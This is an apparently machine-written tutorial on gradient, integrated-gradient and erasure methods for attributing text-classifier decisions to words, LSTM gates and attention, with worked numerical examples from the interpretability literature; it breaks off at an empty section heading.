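# Saliency and erasure methods for text models: from word embeddings to hidden states, attention and gates

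## The models to be explained and the parts inside them

Saliency and erasure methods are used to find which parts of a neural network a particular decision depended on. Suppose a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative correctly labels the sentence "I hate the movie" as negative. We can ask which of the four words led to that label, and also which of the hundreds of intermediate numbers the network computed between the words and the label. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied such methods from image recognition to text, and ran this sentence through three networks.

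If a network correctly labels a sentence containing "hate" and "movie" as negative, it may well have relied on "hate", as most people would. But the correct label doesn't prove this, because a network that had learned to call any sentence containing "movie" negative would give the same answer. A saliency method scores how much each part of the network affects the decision. It does this either with a derivative, which measures how fast the output changes as the part changes slightly, or by erasure, which measures how far the output moves when the part is removed. Both calculations require first identifying the parts.

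### From words to a class score

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first has to turn each word into a list of them. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual method, a lookup table stored as a matrix with one column for every word in the dictionary. When the input contains "hate", the network looks up that word's column, which is called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the network's other weights. The sentiment networks of Li and colleagues used embeddings of 60 numbers, so the four words of "I hate the movie" became 240 numbers.

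At the far end sits the classifier. By then the network has condensed the sentence into a single vector $h$. For each class $k$ the classifier multiplies $h$, entry by entry, by a list of learned weights $w_k$, sums the products and adds a learned constant $b_k$:

$$S_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

This is the class score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

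$$P_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The softmax probability of a class can rise even when its own score stays the same, because it also depends on the scores of the other classes. If "negative" scores 2 and "positive" scores 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the score of "positive" then drops to −1, the probability of "negative" rises to 0.95. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for using class scores instead of probabilities to generate pictures typical of a class. They also used class scores for their saliency maps.

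The derivative of $S$ with respect to one number in an embedding is the rate at which $S$ changes when that number alone changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule. It starts at $S$ and works backward through the network, multiplying the derivative it has so far by the derivative of each operation it reaches. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust them, whereas an explanation keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the embeddings. A single backward pass computes all 240 of these. The same pass also computes derivatives with respect to the intermediate numbers inside the network, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation.

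### Recurrent networks and their gates

A recurrent network works through a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. In the plain version,

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word, and $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights. The tanh function squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After "hate", the hidden state depends on "I" and "hate"; after "movie" it depends on all four words, and that last hidden state goes to the classifier. A hidden state therefore has a position in the sentence, but it doesn't belong to the word at that position. A high score for the hidden state at "movie" may have little to do with "movie".

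A well-known weakness of the plain design is that the derivative tends to shrink toward zero over a long sentence or, if the weights are large, to grow very large. For "hate" to affect the final hidden state here, its effect has to pass through two more rounds of $W$ and tanh, and the slope of tanh is never above 1. A long sentence has many such rounds. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) explains that standard recurrent networks give more credit to more recent inputs.

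The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's remedy from the 1990s. It adds an internal memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control what enters the memory, what stays there and what comes out. Six equations define it. The input gate comes first:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

Combine the current word with the previous hidden state, then squash each entry of the result into the range from 0 to 1. The squashing function is the sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The forget gate and the output gate have the same form, each with weights of its own:

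$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives this step, and the output gate sets how much of the new memory shows in the hidden state. The fourth equation produces the candidate, the new material on offer for the memory:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The ingredients are the same again, but tanh lets the candidate be negative as well as positive. Next comes the cell state:

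$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors multiply entry by entry. So the new memory is the old memory, scaled down by the forget gate, plus the candidate, scaled down by the input gate. The hidden state is what the output gate lets through:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Suppose that, for one entry of these vectors, the old memory is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is −0.5 and the input gate is 0.4. The new memory is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.52. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24.

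Each gate multiplies another vector, called its content. The input gate multiplies the candidate, the forget gate the old cell state, and the output gate the squashed new cell state. Unlike an embedding, which might carry sentiment of its own, a gate only scales its content, so it is awkward to say what the gate "contributed".

The cell state counters this fading. Along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ the derivative is $f_t$, so a forget gate close to 1 passes the gradient back almost unchanged. But $h_{t-1}$ also enters all three gates and the candidate at the next word. "Hate" can therefore affect the final score both through what it adds to the cell state and by changing how far the gates open at "the" and "movie". Anyone who scores the parts inside an LSTM has to account for all of these routes at once.

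Published LSTMs differ in details that matter when comparing scores. The original had no forget gate, which Felix Gers and colleagues introduced in 2000, according to the survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). Many versions have "peepholes", direct connections from the cell state to the gates. The equations above omit them, as do those of Arras and colleagues, who had found peepholes useful for time series but not for language.

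Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested which components the design needs. They trained eight altered versions, three of them with one gate removed, on speech, handwriting and music, and found the forget gate and the tanh in the last equation to be the most critical. This result is about the architecture, averaged over whole datasets and after retraining, whereas saliency addresses what the forget gate did in one trained network when "hate" came in. They also point out that LSTM gradients can be checked by changing one number slightly, running the network again, and comparing the change in the output with the derivative that backpropagation gave.

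Many of the networks in this literature are bidirectional. One LSTM runs from left to right, another from right to left, and the network joins their hidden states at each word, so the joint vector depends on the words on both sides.

### Attention

A classifier that receives only the last hidden state needs that one vector to contain everything relevant. Attention keeps the hidden states of all positions and averages them, using new weights each time. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) for translating English into French, where each French word depends on a different part of the English sentence.

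The calculation starts with an alignment score $e_{ij}$, a raw measure of how well position $i$ on one side matches position $j$ on the other. In the translation model a small network computes it. In the model that Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied, it is the dot product of two hidden states. A softmax over $j$ turns the alignment scores into attention weights, and the weights give the average $v_i$:

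$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad v_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Alignment scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to 1, so increasing one position's weight reduces the total weight on the others.

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that an attention weight reflects the importance of a hidden state in generating the next word. They plotted the weights to show, for instance, that the French "zone" lined up with the English "Area". Ghaeini and colleagues objected that such a plot shows how a model aligns two sentences but not how the alignment affects the decision.

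For any signal in a network, the size of the signal can be very different from how much the decision depends on it. Suppose two positions have identical hidden states. Moving attention weight from one to the other leaves the average unchanged, so the class score cannot change, however large the weights are. Similarly, if a forget gate is at 1 but the memory entry it multiplies is 0, nothing passes through, and closing the gate would make no difference. A gate at 0.05 in front of a large memory entry is a small signal, yet opening it slightly might change the class score a good deal. Plots of gate values and attention weights show only size. Derivatives and erasure are attempts to measure dependence, but they can disagree because a derivative concerns a tiny change and erasure a drastic one.

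### The three tasks

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. One is sentiment classification, which assigns one label to a whole sentence. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, built from 11,855 film-review sentences. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider. Their ratings were grouped into five classes, from very negative to very positive. An easier version of the task has only two classes, positive and negative. Because the ratings cover single words too, one can compare a saliency score for "hate" with people's rating of the word on its own. Agreement would show that the score is plausible, but not that it is faithful to what the network computed.

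In word tagging, the model labels every word. In part-of-speech tagging, the label is the word's grammatical role, such as plural noun or adverb. Collobert and colleagues describe the usual benchmark, which has 45 tags and about 912,000 training tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the *Wall Street Journal*. Named entity recognition finds names and classifies them as persons, locations, organisations or miscellaneous. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* gives the example of a news sentence in which "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. Their English training set has 203,621 tokens of Reuters news.

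Chunking, the other tagging task, divides a sentence into short phrases. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, turn this into a word-labelling task by marking each word as the beginning of a chunk, inside a chunk or outside any chunk. In "the current account deficit", "the" begins a noun phrase and the other three words continue it.

Natural language inference is the task of classifying how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Ghaeini and colleagues use the premise "A kid is playing in the garden". The hypothesis "A kid is having fun in the garden" is labeled entailment. Adding "with her family" to that hypothesis changes the label to neutral, since there is no family in the premise. The hypothesis "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" is labeled contradiction.

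The data come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, with 10,000 set aside for development and another 10,000 for testing. Four more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. A majority of the five annotators agreed on 98% of these, but all five agreed on only 58%. Some of the "correct" answers in SNLI are therefore open to dispute, and someone trying to explain a network's error on such a pair may be explaining a defensible reading.

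### How the methods reached the inside of text models

Saliency in this sense began with images. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and drew the result as a map of the image. They credit a similar, earlier technique to David Baehrens and colleagues (2010). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also from 2013, used a forerunner of erasure, covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output.

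In 2015 Li and colleagues applied derivative-based saliency, already used on pixels, to word embeddings, and tested it mainly on sentiment. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased whole words in sentiment analysis, and single embedding dimensions and hidden units in tagging. Their taggers were small feed-forward networks that took a five-word window as input, made up of the word to be tagged and its neighbours, so the hidden units had no memory of earlier steps. Ghaeini and colleagues later took derivatives with respect to alignment scores and LSTM gates in a natural language inference model. That model processes both sentences with one LSTM layer, aligns them by attention and runs a second LSTM layer over the result.

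## Scoring an input word by gradient or by erasure

The sentiment networks of Li and colleagues represent each word as an embedding of 60 numbers, so scoring "hate" means combining the effects of all 60 into a single score. Gradient and erasure methods do this differently. Both involve decisions that papers often mention only in passing, so two people who report "gradient saliency" for the same word may have computed different things.

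### From a derivative to one number per word

Begin by choosing what to differentiate. One candidate is the class score $S$, which many papers call the logit. Others are the softmax probability $P$ and the training loss, which is $-\log P$ for the true class. Li and colleagues defined saliency on the class score, yet their sentiment heatmaps plot the derivative of the loss. With two classes, the candidates are closely related. Let $D$ be the score of "negative" minus the score of "positive". The probability of "negative" is then $P = \sigma(D)$, and the chain rule gives

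$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial e} = P(1-P)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial e}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial e} = -(1-P)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial e}$$

At $P = 0.99$ the multipliers are 0.0099 and −0.01. Every word in the sentence gets the same multiplier, so choosing between $P$ and the loss doesn't change how the words rank by size. But the small multipliers make comparisons between sentences unreliable, because every word looks unimportant in a sentence the network classifies with high confidence.

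The class score $S$ doesn't shrink in this way, but a word that raises both class scores by the same amount has a large gradient on $S$ and no effect on the decision. Differentiating $D$ avoids both problems, although with more than two classes one has to choose which other class's score to subtract.

A word's gradient score also depends on which class is used. The gradient for the predicted class helps explain the network's decision, while the gradient for the true class, which Li and colleagues used, helps explain how each word affected the score for the right answer. The two differ only when the network is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation.

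Next, approximate the class score near the actual embedding $e$ by a linear function:

$$S(e) \approx w \cdot e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S}{\partial e}$$

The constant $b$ makes the approximation exact at the embedding itself. The idea comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who started from a linear classifier, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Within a small enough neighbourhood, a deep network is approximately linear, with $w$ as its weights. The saliency of each dimension is then the absolute value $|\partial S/\partial e|$.

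Li and colleagues stopped there for sentiment and drew each word as a row of 60 coloured cells. Ranking the words takes one more step, which is to reduce the row to a single number. Suppose an embedding has just two dimensions, with values (1, −2), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.4). Three common reductions give:

- the sum of absolute values, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9
- the Euclidean norm, √(0.25 + 0.16) = 0.64
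- the dot product of gradient and embedding, 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.3

The sum and the norm show how much the word matters, but not whether it counts for or against the class. The dot product, which is gradient × input, is negative here, so the word counts against the class. Simonyan and colleagues reduced the gradient differently, taking the largest absolute value across a pixel's colour channels, which here would be 0.5. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, squared the norm, which gives 0.41. Current language models split rare words into pieces. For these models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends the sum of absolute values or the squared norm, because the scores of the pieces then add up to a score for the word.

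Some papers average the signed gradient instead, which gives 0.45 here. This is hard to defend, because the average can change when the network's computation doesn't. If we flip the sign of the second dimension in every embedding and flip the weights that read it, the network computes the same output, but the gradient becomes (0.5, −0.4) and the average drops to 0.05. The norm and the dot product don't change. However, the norm depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we double every embedding and halve the weights that read them, the norm of the gradient halves, while the dot product stays the same. The dot product, gradient × input, depends on where the embeddings' zero lies. If we add a constant to every embedding and correct for it in the next layer, the dot product changes, while the norm stays the same.

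Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much the reduction matters. They planted invented tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, made the label depend on those tokens, and confirmed that the trained networks relied on them. Then they counted how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. The networks were an LSTM and BERT, a transformer (a network that uses attention in place of recurrence) pretrained to fill in masked words. Across nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, the norm found between 87% and 100% of the planted tokens for BERT, while the signed average found 34% to 46% and gradient × input found 29% to 59%.

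The ranking reversed on the LSTM, which shows that a reduction that works on one architecture can fail on another. Where a single planted token decided the label, gradient × input found it every time, while the norm found it in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so small gaps in their numbers mean little, but these gaps are large. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, also preferred the dot product to the norm, which had done much worse in their preliminary trials.

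Researchers still use gradient × input on large language models. *ABLE* (2026) uses it to score every token of a question against the log-probability of each answer option, partly because the method takes only one forward and one backward pass.

### Where the slope is flat

A tiny model shows what a gradient can miss. Let two words have embeddings of one number each, $a$ and $b$, and let the class score be

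$$S = \tanh(3a) + 0.2\,b, \qquad a = b = 1$$

The score is 1.195, and the first word contributes 0.995 of it. But tanh is almost flat at 3, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is only $3(1 - \tanh^2 3) = 0.03$, while the derivative with respect to $b$ is 0.2. Gradient saliency therefore gives the second word a score almost seven times as high as the first. Gradient × input gives the same two numbers, since both inputs are 1.

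This is called saturation. The derivative correctly shows that a small change in $a$ makes almost no difference, but it does not measure how much $a$ contributed.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, devised for images, averages the gradient over a neighbourhood. They had noticed that the derivative for a single pixel could swing widely between two images that no person could tell apart. So they added random noise to the input $n$ times and averaged the results:

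$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e + \varepsilon_k}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The gradients have to be averaged with their signs, because taking absolute values first makes the fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures and that more than 50 samples added little, but they judged this by eye. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings. Ding and Koehn used 30 samples and set the variance to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix.

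In the tiny model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the score of $a$ from 0.03 to about 0.06, still far below $b$'s score of 0.2. SmoothGrad removes jitter, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

Integrated gradients go to the steep part on purpose. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference value $e'$, such as an embedding of zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual embedding $e$, collecting the gradient on the way. For dimension $i$ the score is

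$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $e$ contains the embeddings of the whole sentence, so all the words move from their reference values at the same time. Summing over a word's dimensions gives its score. With a reference value of zero, the tiny model gives 0.995 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$. These add up to 1.195, the difference between the class score at the input and at the reference. Integrated gradients always have this property, called conservation, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

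A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over $m$ points along the line. With ten points, $a$ scores 0.85 instead of 0.995, and with a hundred it scores 0.98. By conservation, the scores should add up to the actual difference in output, so if they don't, more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system.

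Using probabilities instead of class scores can change the results of integrated gradients, although it doesn't change the order of words under a plain gradient. The multiplier $P(1-P)$ varies along the line, so some parts of the line get more weight than others. Bastings and colleagues found that switching from class scores to probabilities changed the results of integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

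Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from requirements on the scores. If the input and the reference differ in only one part and produce different outputs, that part must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement under saturation. Two networks that compute the same function must also get the same scores. Many curved paths from the reference to the input meet both requirements, and all of them give scores that sum to the difference in output. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user must also choose the reference value, which the proofs don't determine.

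### Erasing the word

Erasure skips the derivative. Run the network on the sentence, take out the word, run it again and subtract:

$$R_t = S(x) - S(x \text{ without word } t)$$

Arras and colleagues give this formula and a second version that uses probabilities instead of class scores. In the tiny model, setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 0.995 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 0.2. Integrated gradients gave the same figures because the effects of $a$ and $b$ add up. The two methods give different figures when words interact.

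Li and colleagues, in the erasure paper of 2016, used a relative measure. They wrote $S$ for the quantity $-\log P$ of the correct label, which is a loss and not a class score, so it appears here as $L$. For a set $E$ of examples and an erased part $d$, their formula reads

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\frac{L(x) - L(x, \neg d)}{L(x)}$$

where $L(x, \neg d)$ is the loss after the erasure. Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693, and the formula gives (0.105 − 0.693)/0.105 = −5.6. As printed, then, the formula is negative when erasure hurts. The tables in the same paper have the opposite sign: "masterpiece" heads the list of important words with 104, and the negative scores belong to words whose removal helps. Leaving the minus sign out of $-\log P$ doesn't resolve the conflict, because it flips the numerator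 and the denominator together. The tables make sense only if the subtraction ran the other way, as $(L(x, \neg d) - L(x))/L(x)$.

On this reading, the measure cannot fall below −1, because a loss cannot be negative, but it has no upper limit. This asymmetry matters when comparing a "harmful" word at −0.9 with a "helpful" one at 104.

Dividing by $L(x)$ also inflates the scores wherever the network is confident. For example, suppose two erasures each halve the probability of the correct label, one from 0.6 to 0.3 and the other from 0.99 to 0.495. Both add 0.693 to the loss, but the first scores 1.4 and the second 69, because the original losses were 0.511 and 0.010. A few sentences with confident predictions can therefore dominate an average over many. A more confident network will also tend to get higher scores than a less confident one, even if erasure reduces the probability of the correct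 label by the same proportion in both. The undivided difference in loss is safer for comparing networks.

The choice of unit can change how important a token appears. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment network gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890. The comma scores 0.089 as a difference in probability, 2.5 as a change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds $P/(1-P)$, which is the unit Kim and colleagues prefer, and 4.5 on the relative measure.

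The methods also differ in how much computation they need. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every word, while erasure needs a separate forward pass for each word.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Passes for a sentence of $T$ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad (noise 0.2) | 0.06 | 0.2 | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
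| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.995 | 0.2 | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| Erasure to zero | 0.995 | 0.2 | $T + 1$ forward |

Each pass through a recurrent network takes $T$ steps, so computation grows with $T$ for a gradient and with $T^2$ for erasure, as Arras and colleagues point out. For a 120-word review, a gradient takes 240 steps and erasure about 14,400. For a 20-word sentence, erasure takes 21 forward passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 100 points, and the network can process the erased copies in one batch.

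### What takes the word's place

A network always receives some input, so erasing a word requires choosing a neutral value to replace it. Suppose that value is 0.5 instead of 0 in the tiny model, perhaps because 0.5 is the average embedding. Replacing $a$ now lowers the score by tanh(3) − tanh(1.5) = 0.09, and replacing $b$ lowers it by 0.10, so $b$ now ranks above $a$ even though the network is the same.

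Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient × input also depends on a reference value, implicitly zero, because it linearly estimates the effect of setting the input to zero. They suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For text, the usual choices are a zero vector, a special token, an average embedding, another word, or deleting the word.

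The simplest baseline is a zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it corresponds to no word but report that it works. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

Deleting a word moves every later word one position earlier. In a recurrent network, deletion also removes a time step, whereas replacing the word's embedding with zeros keeps the step, so the hidden state passes through the recurrent weights one more time. The two methods can therefore give different scores even when the word carried no information. Arras and colleagues used only zeros because deletion had done worse in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement.

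Special tokens include the padding token that fills up short inputs, the token for unknown words, and the mask token that models like BERT learn to fill in. A common test is whether the network's output is near zero when the token fills the whole input, so that the scores add up to the output itself. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) ran this test on inputs of several lengths. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for the mask token and 1.12 for the padding token. When the input was a single token, both failed, with outputs of 1.36 and 1.40.

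The choice of reference can determine whether integrated gradients works. When Bastings and colleagues applied the method to BERT's class scores on long film reviews, it found the single planted token 59% of the time with a zero reference, 99% with the mask token and 28% with the padding token. But Kim and colleagues rejected the mask token for classifiers because it appears in BERT's pretraining but not in the classifier's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model trained with masked tokens throughout, and notes that autoregressive models, which produce text from left to right, have no token that they have learned to treat as missing information.

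The baseline for integrated gradients can also be an average embedding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists this option beside zero, mask and padding, and takes the average over the model's whole vocabulary. Every baseline keeps the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged, so they get a score of zero. The paper also describes a variant, Sequential IG, that moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding while holding the others fixed. By conservation, the word's total score must equal the change in output between the sentence with that word masked and the real sentence, which is the erasure score with a mask token. Sequential IG also breaks this score down by embedding dimension, but it takes many times more computation than erasure.

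All of these fixed values can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, an objection that bears on whether the scores are right at all. Sampled replacement tries to avoid it. Kim and colleagues mask the word, have BERT estimate how likely each other word is in the gap, and average the classifier's output over these candidates:

$$P(y \mid x \text{ without } x_t) = \sum_{v} P(y \mid x_t = v)\; p(v \mid \text{rest of } x)$$

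One candidate to replace the comma before "great fun" is "a", which has a likelihood of 0.009 and leaves the positive probability at 0.977. Another is "not", which lowers the probability to 0.457 but has a likelihood of only 0.002. Together, these candidates lower the average by about 0.001, whereas the padding token lowered the probability by 0.089.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed much the same method and explained why grammar matters. If a classifier labels every ungrammatical sentence negative and "It's a masterpiece" positive, deleting almost any word from that sentence makes it ungrammatical and flips the label, so almost every word looks important. In a sentence already labeled negative, no deletion changes the label, so no word looks important.

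They also compared the variants on real data. The scores from sampled replacement had a correlation of 0.60 with those from deletion on a natural language inference task, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on a task of judging grammaticality. Their correlation with gradient × input scores was close to zero on all three. These figures show that the methods disagree, but not which one is right.

Testing every entry in BERT's vocabulary as a replacement would take more than 30,000 forward passes for each word of the sentence, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates whose likelihood is below a small threshold. Averaging over replacements can also hide large differences between them. Harbecke and Alt drew replacements for "forced" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The predicted probability that the sentence was negative stayed close to 1 with "cold" but fell to 0.0007 with "warm". They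 therefore report the standard deviation as a second score, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of which word fills it.

Sampling replacements from a language model also changes what the score measures. If the language model can predict the original word from its neighbours, the classifier's average output barely changes and the word scores near zero, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) defends the low score by arguing that such a word adds almost no information. That is reasonable for measuring what a word adds to its context, but misleading for finding out which words the classifier relied on. The paper also notes that a replacement usually needs the same number of tokens as the original, which rules out many natural alternatives.

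### When words back each other up

Suppose the tiny model is instead $S = \max(a, b)$, again with both inputs at 1. Erasing either input alone leaves the score at 1, because the other input is still 1. Single-word erasure therefore gives both words zero, although erasing the pair reduces the score to 0. A model could behave like this on a review that contains both "dreadful" and "pathetic".

Gradients have trouble here too. At an exact tie the derivative doesn't exist, so software fills in a value by convention. If $b$ is 0.9 instead, the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and integrated gradients from zero give the same split because $a$ stays larger than $b$ along the line. The scores add up to the right total, but they don't show that $b$ alone would have given nine tenths of it.

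Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network where gradients and single erasures both fail. Its output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so both gradients are zero and removing either input leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero do better. As the two inputs increase together from zero, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

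Interaction can also make erasure count too much. If $S = \min(a, b)$, erasing either word takes the score from 1 to 0, so the two erasure scores add up to 2, twice the score being explained. Integrated gradients add up to the correct total but may divide it oddly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(a, b)$ with inputs of 1 and 3, where integrated gradients credit everything to the smaller input. The Shapley value, an older rule from economics, adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages their effects, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective" and note that the number of orders becomes enormous as the number of inputs grows.

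The direct remedy for redundancy is to erase words together. A 20-word sentence has a manageable 190 pairs but more than a million possible sets of words. Kim and colleagues extend their sampling to pairs and larger groups by drawing one replacement after another, which multiplies the computation again. Scoring every set is infeasible for anything longer than a short sentence, so it is more practical to search for one informative set.

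### The smallest set that changes the label

The erasure paper of Li and colleagues frames the search as a question about the label. Find the smallest set of words $D$ such that the classifier gives the text a different label once those words are gone:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x - D) \neq \text{label}(x)$$

Suppose the tiny models call a text positive when $S$ is above 0.5. For $\tanh(3a) + 0.2b$, the search returns only the first word, since removing it lowers the score to 0.2. For $\max(a, b)$, it returns both words, which reveals the redundancy that erasing one word at a time missed.

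They applied the idea to hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and were too long to try every set of words. So they trained a second network, called a policy, by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out choices and gets a reward for good ones. The policy goes through the text word by word, reads the classifier's internal representation at each word, and outputs a probability of removing it. A choice $z_t = 1$ removes word $t$, and $z_t = 0$ keeps it. The classifier then labels the remaining text. The basic reward is 0 if the label stays the same and $1/|D|$ if it changes, where $|D|$ is the number of words removed. Changing the label by removing one word therefore earns 1, and removing five earns 0.2.

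A further term discourages scattered removals:

$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(x - D) \neq \text{label}(x)\big] \;-\; \gamma \sum_{\text{sentences}}\;\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The sum counts the switches between keeping and removing words within each sentence. Suppose $\gamma = 0.05$ and removing two words flips the label. If the words are adjacent in the middle of a sentence, there are two switches and the reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If they are apart, there are four switches and the reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The policy therefore tends to remove whole phrases, which are easier to read but may include a word that has no effect on the label.

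Training can't use ordinary backpropagation from the reward to the policy, because removing a word is an all-or-nothing choice. Li and colleagues sample a pattern of removals, compute its reward, and adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\,\big(R - r_0\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(z)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the pattern and $r_0$ is the reward that another small network predicts for this text. A pattern that beats the prediction becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout.

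The result is an approximation, so a long list of removed words may mean either that the classifier relied on many words or that the policy searched badly. The search also treats all label changes equally, so on the hotel ratings, which run from 1 to 5, a change from 5 to 4 counts as much as a change from 5 to 1. The smallest set may not be unique, either. With $\min(a, b)$, removing either word is enough, but a search that returns "a" doesn't reveal that "b" would also have worked.

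Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, fix the size of the set instead and search for the best one. They search separately for the set that best preserves the classifier's confidence when only those words remain and the set that lowers it most when those words are removed. These searches can pick different words. With $\max(a, b)$, keeping either word preserves the score, but both must be removed to lower it. On six text classification datasets, they gave every method the same computing budget and included random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. Only their own method, a local search that improves several candidate sets in parallel, consistently beat random search, while integrated gradients did not.

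## What word-level scores showed in sentiment analysis and tagging

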